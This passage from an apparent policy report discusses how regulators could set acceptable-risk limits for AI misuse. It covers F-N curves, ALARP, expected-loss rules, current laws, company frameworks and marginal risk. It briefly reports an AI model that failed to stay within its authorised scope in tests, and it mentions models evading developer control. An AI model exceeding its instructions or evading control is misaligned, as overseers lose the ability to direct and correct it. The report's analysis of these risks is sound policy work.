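The slope k also determines whether a heavy-tailed activity can meet the limit at all. If death tolls follow a Pareto law with tail exponent α, the F-N curve falls in proportion to 1/N^α. When α is less than k, the curve eventually crosses the limit, however rare the attacks are. Clauset and colleagues estimated α at 1.38 for terrorist attacks, so sufficiently rare attacks could meet a limit with k = 1 but not one with k = 2. Even if attacks killing at least one person were a hundred times rarer than the k = 2 limit allows, the curve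 would cross that limit at about 1,700 deaths.

### National limits

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at one major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where government ministers judged the risk to nearby residents just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, so there is no particular reason to expect it to suit deliberate attacks.

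The criterion fixes only one point on the line, so a regulator must choose a slope, k, to extend it to 1,000 deaths. The limit for 1,000 deaths would be 1 in 100,000 a year at k = 1 and 1 in 2 million a year at k = 2.

The Dutch guideline for industrial sites sets C at 1 in 1,000 and k at 2. For 50 deaths, it gives a limit of 1 in 2.5 million a year, which is 500 times stricter than the British one. According to TU Delft, authorities can allow a site that exceeds the line if they justify the decision, but they must also justify the risk from a site that stays below it.

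A Dutch committee on flood defences proposed a general rule that helps explain the slope: limit the average number of deaths a year plus three times the standard deviation. For a rare accident that kills N people with probability p, the average is small compared with the standard deviation, which is about N√p. With 1,000 independent sites, the standard deviation of the total is about N√(1,000p). If the limit for the whole country is 3 deaths, then 3N√(1,000p) can be at most 3, so p can be at most 0.001/N², which is the Dutch line.

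The average plus three standard deviations is about $1.1 billion for activity A and about $96 billion for activity B, so the rule clearly separates the two invented activities from the start of the report. But the standard deviation is infinite for an uncapped Pareto law with α of 2 or less, so the rule can't be used for some heavy-tailed losses even though their average is finite.

Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly frequency of accidents that kill 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million, a British figure for transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, a Swiss figure for fixed installations and tunnels. By contrast, many regulators share one figure for an individual's risk of death, 1 in a million a year.

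The limits may span a hundred-thousandfold range partly because they cover different amounts of activity. If 1,000 sites each have a 1-in-a-billion yearly chance of a disaster, the yearly chance for the whole industry is about 1 in a million. An AI regulator would have to decide whether a limit applies to one model, one company or the whole industry.

Basing a limit on the risks people tolerated in the past is also questionable. Griesmeyer and Okrent, in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria* (1981), point out that this assumes people understood and accepted those risks, and that neither is generally true. The objection applies to the Canvey Island figure, which records what ministers were willing to tolerate at an existing site.

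A published limit may also go largely unenforced. According to estimates from the 2000s, about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites exceeded the 1-in-5,000 criterion. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (COMAH is the British law on major accident hazards) states that the policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk, meaning the risk of many deaths at once. Operators were expected to make cheaper improvements voluntarily and larger ones when equipment came up for replacement.

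### As low as reasonably practicable

Under British law, an operator may have to reduce a risk further even when it is already within the limit. HSE divides risks into three regions. Risks above an upper limit are unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional circumstances. Risks below a much lower limit are broadly acceptable, and regulators usually ask for nothing more. Operators must keep risks between the two limits "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing them until the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

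In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million. Suppose a safeguard costs £3 million a year and prevents an average of two deaths a year. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, because the cost is one and a half times the benefit. Under ALARP the operator would probably have to install it, because the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If the safeguard cost £100 million a year, the operator could refuse.

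ALARP sets no fixed point at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, and Koessler and colleagues report complaints that it is vague, encourages excessive caution and holds back innovation. But the vagueness lets regulators take large disasters into account. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes guidance that the judgement about disproportion should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go", so a regulator can demand more spending to prevent a disaster without choosing a value for k.

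ALARP can help with AI misuse because it depends on the effect of one safeguard rather than on the total risk. Suppose a filter on a model costs $20 million a year and might prevent an attack that would kill 100,000 people. At $10 million per life, the attack would cost $1 trillion, so the filter is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of the attack by at least 1 in 50,000. If a regulator regards costs up to five times the benefit as proportionate, a reduction of 1 in 250,000 is enough. Experts who cannot agree on the chance of an attack might still agree that the filter reduces it by at least that much.

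### A model that passes one limit and fails another

In this invented example, an AI model adds three kinds of attack to those that would happen without it. The regulator allows two expected deaths a year. It is also considering two F-N limits, one with k = 1 and C = 1 and the other with k = 2 and C = 10. Both allow an attack that kills ten or more people once every ten years.

| Deaths per attack | Yearly rate | Expected deaths per year | F(N) | Limit at k = 1 | Limit at k = 2 |
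|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.10055 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.00055 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 |

Each F(N) figure includes the rates in the rows below it. The model is expected to cause 1.05 deaths a year, which is within the limit of two. It also meets the F-N limit with k = 1, but it fails with k = 2 because the worst attack is 500 times as frequent as that limit allows.

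The developer could pass by reducing the rate of the worst attack from 1 in 20,000 a year to 1 in 10 million. It would also pass if better vaccines or a faster emergency response reduced that attack's death toll to below about 450. Preventing every small attack would not be enough to pass, although it would cut expected deaths almost in half. A limit on expected deaths lets the developer reduce whichever harm is easiest to prevent, while the steeper F-N limit requires it to deal with the worst attack.

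The result also depends on what counts as one event. Suppose that once in 10,000 years a criminal group uses the model to disable 40 hospitals, and 25 patients die at each. If the campaign counts as one event with 1,000 deaths, it is ten times as frequent as the k = 2 limit allows. If each hospital counts as a separate event, the rate of attacks with 25 deaths is 0.004 a year, which is below the limit of 0.016, so the campaign passes. The choice rarely matters for an explosion at a chemical plant, but it does for software that an attacker can use against many targets. A regulator could avoid the problem by counting all deaths from one coordinated campaign as one event.

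### Is one disaster worse than a thousand separate deaths?

People who object to steep limits often start from the principle that every life counts equally. Someone who dies in an attack loses as much whether they die alone or with 999 others. On this view, a limit with k = 2 can lead to more deaths, because it may require a developer to spend money preventing one expected death from a rare catastrophe when the same money could prevent five from small attacks.

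However, a disaster can do damage that the same number of separate deaths would not. In a country of 60 million people, 1,000 extra deaths spread over a year would have little effect on hospitals. If the same number died in one town in a week, the town's hospital might be overwhelmed and some of its staff might be among the dead. A disaster could also kill most speakers of a language, which would be an irreversible loss.

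An average can include much of this extra damage. If an attack kills 1,000 people directly and an overwhelmed hospital then loses another 300 patients, the average can count all 1,300 deaths. The extra damage is a good reason to count indirect harm but a weaker reason to choose k = 2, which requires an attack that kills 1,000 people to be a million times rarer than one that kills a single person. Harm alone would justify that limit only if the disruption made each death in the disaster a thousand times as bad as a separate death. That is hard to believe of most disasters on this scale, but less so of one that brings down a government or a health system.

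#### What surveys show

TU Delft notes that people have justified k = 2 by the public's aversion to large numbers of deaths, but the survey evidence for this aversion is weak. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) define catastrophe aversion as a preference for a narrower spread of losses when the average is the same. They reviewed studies of attitudes to social risks and found more evidence against this preference than for it.

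Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995), in *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, found that the value placed on safety should be considerably higher for the London Underground than for roads. The difference seemed to come entirely from how much control passengers had, whether they had chosen the risk, and who was responsible, not from the possibility of a large accident. Covey, Robinson and colleagues (2010), in *Responsibility, scale and the valuation of rail safety*, also found that people gave more weight to preventing deaths caused by railway failures than to preventing deaths caused by an adult victim's own irresponsible behaviour.

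Public reactions to real accidents also depend on more than the death toll. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licensing for companies that run adventure activities. HSE notes that the historical risk of death was low and that regulators normally reserved such licensing for dangers like explosives and nuclear plants. People expected a very high standard of care from companies in charge of children.

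These findings may support stricter limits on misuse, but for a different reason. Victims of a biological attack have no control over it, and somebody is to blame, whether it kills one person or 10,000. A regulator who gave weight to this would lower C, which tightens the limit for every death toll, and leave k unchanged. But the case for lowering C is uncertain. *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007) reported that people in focus groups, 78 in total, particularly dreaded some causes of death, including murder. However, low existing risks tended to offset the effect of dread, and the paper recommended using the same value for preventing a death from every cause it studied.

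The transport surveys cover accidents far smaller than the worst biological attacks. People may also answer differently as citizens choosing a policy than as passengers thinking of their own safety. One part of the report by Chilton and colleagues suggests that the scale of an accident may matter more to people when they answer as citizens.

#### Inconsistent limits

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object to F-N limits of any slope. One of their objections is that whether an activity passes depends only on the point where its curve is highest relative to the limit. Under a limit with k = 1 and C = 0.01, a model whose only possible attack kills 1,000 people fails if the attack's rate is 1.1 in 100,000 a year, although it causes only 0.011 expected deaths a year. A model that lies exactly on the line for every death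 toll up to 1,000 passes, although it causes almost seven times as many expected deaths and is nearly as likely to kill 1,000 people at once.

The more serious complaint is that F-N limits can give different answers depending on how the same risks are described. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example with k = 1 and C = 1. One system kills ten people on average once in ten years, and another kills 100 people on average once in 100 years. Each is exactly at the limit. Together they should be exactly at a limit twice as high, but their combined curve reaches only 55% of it.

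A company could exploit this by combining products. If both systems had accidents 50% more often, each would fail on its own, but the bundle would still pass the doubled limit. If the regulator did not double the limit for the bundle, two systems that were acceptable separately would become unacceptable if one company owned both.

#### Giving large losses more weight

Evans and Verlander recommend minimising expected disutility, which is the average harm when each outcome is weighted by how bad it is. Disutility can rise faster than the death toll. For example, a regulator could count an attack that kills N people as N^1.2 separate deaths, so 1,000 deaths in one attack would count as about 4,000. In the invented example, the model's score would rise from 1.05 to about 4.0, so the model would fail a limit of two.

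This approach seems to be the best answer to the charge of inconsistency. Scores for separate products add up, so a company gains nothing by splitting or combining them, as long as the regulator defines events consistently. The approach also requires the regulator to state openly how much worse a large disaster is. A regulator who rejects any extra weight for large disasters can set the exponent to 1, which gives the ordinary average.

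But a regulator who gives larger death tolls extra weight also needs to know more about the largest events, which have the fewest records. The weighted average of an uncapped Pareto law is finite only if α is greater than the exponent on N. With Clauset and colleagues' figure of 1.38 for terrorism, the average is finite for an exponent of 1.2 and infinite for 1.5.

### The ruin argument

In a 2014 paper on the precautionary principle, Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read, Raphael Douady, Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam argued that cost-benefit analysis fails when an activity could cause irreversible harm to all of humanity or the ecosystem. A gambler who risks everything on each bet will eventually lose it all, however good the odds, and cannot win it back. Similarly, if society accepts a 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin every year, the chance of ruin within 10,000 years is 63%, and it approaches certainty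 over longer periods. They concluded that society should avoid such activities unless they are almost certainly safe.

HSE holds a related view, that society regards some consequences as too extreme to risk, however unlikely. On an F-N graph, this limit would appear as a vertical line at some death toll, beyond which no frequency is acceptable.

The arithmetic is correct, but the argument is weaker if the risk falls over time. If the yearly chance of ruin starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves every ten years, the chance that ruin ever happens is about 2%. Avoiding the risk altogether may also be impossible, because refusing a technology can be dangerous too. A model that might help somebody build a pathogen might also help researchers develop a vaccine against a natural one.

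The ruin argument also applies to far fewer events than an F-N limit covers. An attack that killed 10,000 people would be terrible, but humanity would recover, so the threat of ruin gives no reason to choose k = 2 for disasters of that size. For extinction, an ordinary limit on average deaths is already extremely strict. A limit of two expected deaths a year would allow the death of 8 billion people only once in 4 billion years, even without counting future generations. The ruin argument does give a reason not to approve an activity merely because somebody has estimated an extremely small probability that nobody can check.

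### Checking the limit when nobody knows the frequency

Showing with 95% confidence that an accident rate is below 1 in 5,000 a year takes about 15,000 years without an accident. Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites could accumulate that many site-years in eleven years, although this would check only the average rate across sites. Ten AI models observed for ten years would provide 100 model-years, which, without an accident, would show only that the rate is below about 3 in 100 a year. Those model-years would also not be independent, because the same attackers could choose among the models.

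The estimate must therefore come from scenarios, but Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period for estimating risk might suit companies' planning, but point out that it could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. A limit on yearly frequency should include attacks that a release makes possible in later years, especially if the developer publishes the model's weights.

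A regulator can calculate how rare serious attempts would have to be for the model to pass. Suppose experts agree that, with the help of the model in the invented example, at least one serious attempt in 1,000 would kill 10,000 people. To meet the k = 2 limit, serious attempts would have to happen less than once in 10,000 years. That is not credible, since the Japanese sect that released sarin in Tokyo in 1995 had already tried to spread anthrax, so the regulator could refuse the model without knowing the true frequency. To meet the k = 1 limit, serious attempts would have to happen less than once in ten years, and there is too little historical evidence to tell whether they are that rare.

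The steeper limit is easier to apply in this case only because almost any plausible frequency of attempts would breach it. A regulator still needs an upper bound on that frequency to approve a model under either limit. Intelligence agencies might know more than developers about who is trying, but even they could miss a small group.

Because companies benefit from low estimates, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate each stage of a biological attack, from the initial idea to the release. Each assessor can then less easily see how their answer affects the final decision. This makes it harder to aim for a chosen result, but it does not supply the missing data.

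Because the estimates are so poor, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. If a model appeared to exceed an F-N limit, the developer might have to pay for more outside tests, or notify its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the release. The Dutch guideline similarly requires an authority to explain its decision when a risk exceeds the line. For AI misuse, the regulator could also require an explanation when the estimate is below the line, including the evidence for the assumed frequency of attempts.

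## Where laws and AI companies draw the line now

An F-N limit gives the highest acceptable frequency for each death toll. The laws and company policies that applied to frontier AI in October 2026 mostly describe a disaster without stating what frequency is acceptable.

### California and New York

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, centers on "catastrophic risk". The unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, with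 no meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

Much cyber misuse falls outside this definition. If criminals closely direct a model while it breaks into a power company, humans are overseeing the attack, so the damage may not count, however large. Help with a biological weapon counts whether or not a human is in charge.

The loss from Activity B's attack is a thousand times the law's dollar figure, but the law gives no way to tell whether a 1-in-1,000 chance is "material". A severity threshold without a probability does not set an acceptable loss, because a $1 billion incident has an expected loss of $100 million a year if its yearly chance is 1 in 10, and $1,000 a year if it is 1 in a million.

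SB 53 requires developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that sets their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and to follow it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. The law does not forbid the release of a model that poses a catastrophic risk, but a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

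New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendment that replaced its text dropped the ban.

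### The European code of practice

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closer to an acceptance rule. Companies that sign it promise to develop, sell or use a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, the companies must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess it again.

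For cyberattacks and biological weapons, a company must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, but terms such as "unlikely" and "high" are enough. The company decides which tiers are acceptable and justifies its decision to the EU's AI Office.

The code also requires a safety margin that accounts for tests that miss some of a model's abilities, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and attackers who bypass the safeguards. Suppose a company's limit is an expected loss of $1 billion a year and its estimate is $200 million. The model passes if the margin allows for a threefold error ($600 million) but fails if it allows for a tenfold error ($2 billion). The margin could therefore provide much of the protection against errors in estimating rare, extreme losses,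 but the code requires only that it be "appropriate". For biological attacks, there is no record of past accuracy on which to base its size.

The code is voluntary, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, but the duties behind it in the EU's AI Act are legally binding. Companies that don't follow the code can show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce those duties, for example by demanding information or recalling a model.

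### Three company frameworks

Anterola and colleagues compare the cyber thresholds of the three companies whose frameworks have drawn the most attention. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a goal. The framework as a whole is meant to prevent severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, far above California's figures.

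Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0, September 2025) is the only one of the three whose cyber threshold mentions expected harm. A model crosses the threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The wording leaves open how much harm is severe, and whether the average harm must be severe or only the harm from a single attack. Some people might not call Activity B's average added harm of $1 billion a year severe, but a trillion-dollar attack certainly is.

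Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 postponed the decision, and version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category, although the company still tests its models' cyber abilities. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company does have thresholds for biology, but they are defined in words, so it has to judge whether a model has crossed them. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons, though without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

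The table compares the two laws, the code and the companies' cyber thresholds.

| Rule | Severity | Acceptable probability | Time period | Baseline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion, in one incident | none | none | leaves out information available without AI models | publish a framework and follow it, or face fines |
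| New York, RAISE Act | as in California | none | none | as in California | as in California, with higher fines for repeat violations |
| EU code | company decides | company decides | none | none | proceed only if the company finds the risk acceptable |
| OpenAI | thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | none | none | none | High: safeguards before release; Critical: also during development |
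| Google DeepMind | "severe scale" | none | none | a world without generative AI | review of safeguards before release |
| Anthropic | no cyber threshold | none | none | none | testing without a set response |

The two laws and OpenAI's framework define severity with numbers, but none of the six sets an acceptable probability, so none sets an acceptable-loss threshold. A legislature may have good reasons to define only severity, since companies can still use that definition to decide which dangers to investigate, and nobody could yet defend a number for the acceptable probability of biological attacks. But without a probability limit, two companies can follow the same rule and accept very different risks.

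### A capability threshold decides a release

A capability threshold shaped the release of OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. On 7 August, Reuters reported, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model would reach a critical level of capability, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, the company named it the first model at the Critical cyber level. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. On 3 September OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

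The threshold determined who could use which functions. Because a company can check this kind of limit by testing the model, OpenAI did not have to estimate how many attacks would follow or how much damage they would do.

However, the classification does not show how much risk remains after the restrictions. Suppose unrestricted access to a model creates a 1-in-10 chance each year of a trillion-dollar attack, and restrictions remove 99% of that risk. The remaining chance is 1 in 1,000, the same as activity B's, and the expected loss is $1 billion a year. If the original chance were 1 in 1,000, the same restrictions would leave an expected loss of $10 million a year. The model could cross the same threshold and get the same restrictions in both cases.

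In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This problem is separate from misuse, and a limit on abilities alone would not catch it, because two models with the same abilities can differ in how often they exceed their instructions.

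### From an acceptable risk to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues want companies to keep using capability thresholds but to derive them from a risk threshold. A company, or preferably a regulator, first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then model how particular abilities could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit. They use the same model to identify which safeguards would bring the risk back under the limit, and the company commits to those safeguards in advance.

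Suppose a regulator will let the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 10,000 people rise by at most 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that experts think five groups a year make a serious attempt, and that they estimate each group's chance of success with different levels of help.

| What the model can do | Chance of success per attempt | Yearly chance of an attack | Increase due to the model |
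|---|---|---|---|
| nothing useful | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | none |
| answer textbook questions | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| also correct a novice's laboratory mistakes | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | about 1 in 2,200 |

A model that answers textbook questions keeps the increase in risk within the limit, but one that corrects laboratory mistakes raises it to four and a half times the limit. The regulator would therefore set the capability threshold at the ability to correct laboratory mistakes. Safeguards for a model above the threshold would have to prevent at least 78% of the added risk. The developer of the next model would only have to test whether it can correct such mistakes.

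The method still depends on an estimate of the number of attempts. If 50 groups a year tried instead of five, even answering textbook questions would exceed the limit fivefold, and the threshold would be in the wrong place. But the analysts make this estimate before the company has a finished, expensive model awaiting approval, so the company has less reason to want a particular answer and outside experts have time to dispute it.

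Starting from a risk threshold also makes it easier to change safeguards. A company that promises to use a specific filter once a model reaches a certain capability may be stuck with that filter after something better appears. If it instead promises to keep risk below a limit, it can switch to any safeguard that does so. But Koessler and colleagues would not set the capability threshold from the risk threshold alone, partly because someone must also decide how to weigh benefits against harms, how much safeguards may cost, and how cautious to be under uncertainty. They regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to settle these questions.

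The amount of computing power used to train a model is easy to measure early on but is a very imperfect guide to danger, so it should be used only to pick out models for closer study. SB 53 and the RAISE Act use it in roughly this way, since both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

### How far companies have got

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk that a company will accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

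A company that states no risk tolerance still accepts some level of risk, which its choice of safeguards implies. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders then find it hard to examine that level or to notice when the company starts accepting more risk. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on involving internal auditors, who might notice such a change.

These scores measure what companies wrote down rather than what they did. They also depend on the assessors' judgement and on a standard that members of the same organisation, SaferAI, helped to develop. The differences between areas are more informative than how high the scores are. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk. Companies could therefore improve their governance a great deal by copying each other, but they would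 find much less good practice to copy in risk analysis.

Ziosi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of unsolved problem in managing AI risk: disagreement about the science, conflict with established risk management, and failure to apply what people already agree on. For biological attacks, the missing probabilities are arguably a problem of the first kind, since nobody knows how to estimate them well. For common cyberattacks, they look more like the third, because usable methods exist. In standard risk management, an organisation should choose its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses any particular risk. A company that waits for its test results before deciding what is acceptable can choose a criterion that its model already meets.

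### Risk tiers

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together, proposes a common scale for AI systems. It would sort them by expected harm into categories such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable". Each tier would come with safeguards that the company had chosen in advance. Developers would classify a system before training it and again at set points, including after its release, since new tools or new users can change the risk.

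The tiers would come from a grid of likelihood and severity. In the group's illustration, an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of minor harm and a 5% chance of serious harm might both be unacceptable. A grid that strictly followed expected harm would put activities A and B in the same tier. A regulator who wanted to treat B more strictly could put its cell in a higher tier, which would have much the same effect as a steep F-N limit.

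The group recommends tiers based on scenarios for risks that nobody can quantify, and tiers based on capabilities where scenarios fail too. It expects numerical thresholds to work best for cyberattacks, partly because minor harms will probably come before major ones. It reasons that attackers will be able to use AI against weak systems before strong ones, and that incident reports will show how the danger is growing. This is plausible for crime that resembles activity A, but less reassuring for attackers who want destruction rather than small thefts, or for a flaw in software that thousands of firms share. A contagious pathogen might cause no minor harms to observe first.

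Caputo and colleagues also stress that society accepts the combined risk from all AI companies. Current frameworks deal with one company at a time, and they can hide the total risk if they count only marginal risk.

### Marginal risk

The argument for counting only marginal risk is that withholding a model prevents only the harm its release would have added. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one may protect nobody and deprive defenders and researchers of a useful tool. Some rules already reflect this reasoning. SB 53 excludes risks from information that people can find in much the same form without an AI model. The European code exempts a model from its security commitment, which covers theft of the weights, if anyone can download a more capable model.

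A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline. Suppose a biological attack has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 in a world without AI. Ten companies then release equally capable models, and the chance rises to 1 in 1,000. Attackers need only one of the models, so any one of them alone would have had the same effect. Each model therefore adds 9 in 10,000 compared with a world without AI, but nothing compared with a world that already has the other nine. With the second baseline, all ten companies can correctly report no marginal risk, although together they have made the attack ten times as likely.

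When companies' models help different attackers or enable different attacks, the risks add up, so ten models that each stay within a limit can together far exceed it. If ten more companies released similar models, the total risk would roughly double, even if every company stayed within its limit.

A baseline that moves with each release causes a similar problem over time. If a company may raise the risk by up to 10% over its previous model, the risk after ten releases at the limit is 2.6 times the original, and after twenty it is 6.7 times. A company could also split one large jump into several smaller releases, each within the limit. A fixed baseline prevents this. For its High biological threshold, version 2 of OpenAI's framework compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so later models do not make the comparison more lenient. However, a fixed baseline becomes harder to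 measure as fewer people work without AI.

Critics object that other people's recklessness is a poor excuse for adding to a danger. A chemical plant isn't allowed to leak poison just because the plant next door does. One company's release can also push rivals to release sooner or with weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could lower standards across the industry. Companies could also avoid responsibility by blaming one another.

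Companies can reply that holding back alone may achieve little and let a less careful rival take the lead. Anthropic describes safety as "a collective action problem" for this reason, according to Anterola and colleagues. This argument is fairly convincing when the rival's model is already public and nobody can recall it. It is much weaker before anyone has released such a model, because the few companies able to build one could all wait if they agreed to or if a law required it. The argument therefore supports a common limit better than it supports letting each company judge itself against the others.

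A regulator could use both baselines. The world as it is now, including rivals' models, is the relevant comparison for judging whether one more safeguard is worthwhile. Judging whether the total risk from AI is acceptable requires a fixed baseline and an industry-wide limit. If that limit were 1 in 1,000 a year, ten developers might each receive an allowance of about 1 in 10,000. The regulator would need to reserve part of the industry limit for newcomers or reduce everyone's share when they arrived. It would also have to count each possible attack only once, even if several models could have helped with it.

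No single developer can calculate that total, because each knows its own model but not its rivals' safeguards or the number of attackers. Caputo and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes supply information about the wider threat. None of the six rules in the table includes a limit for the whole industry.
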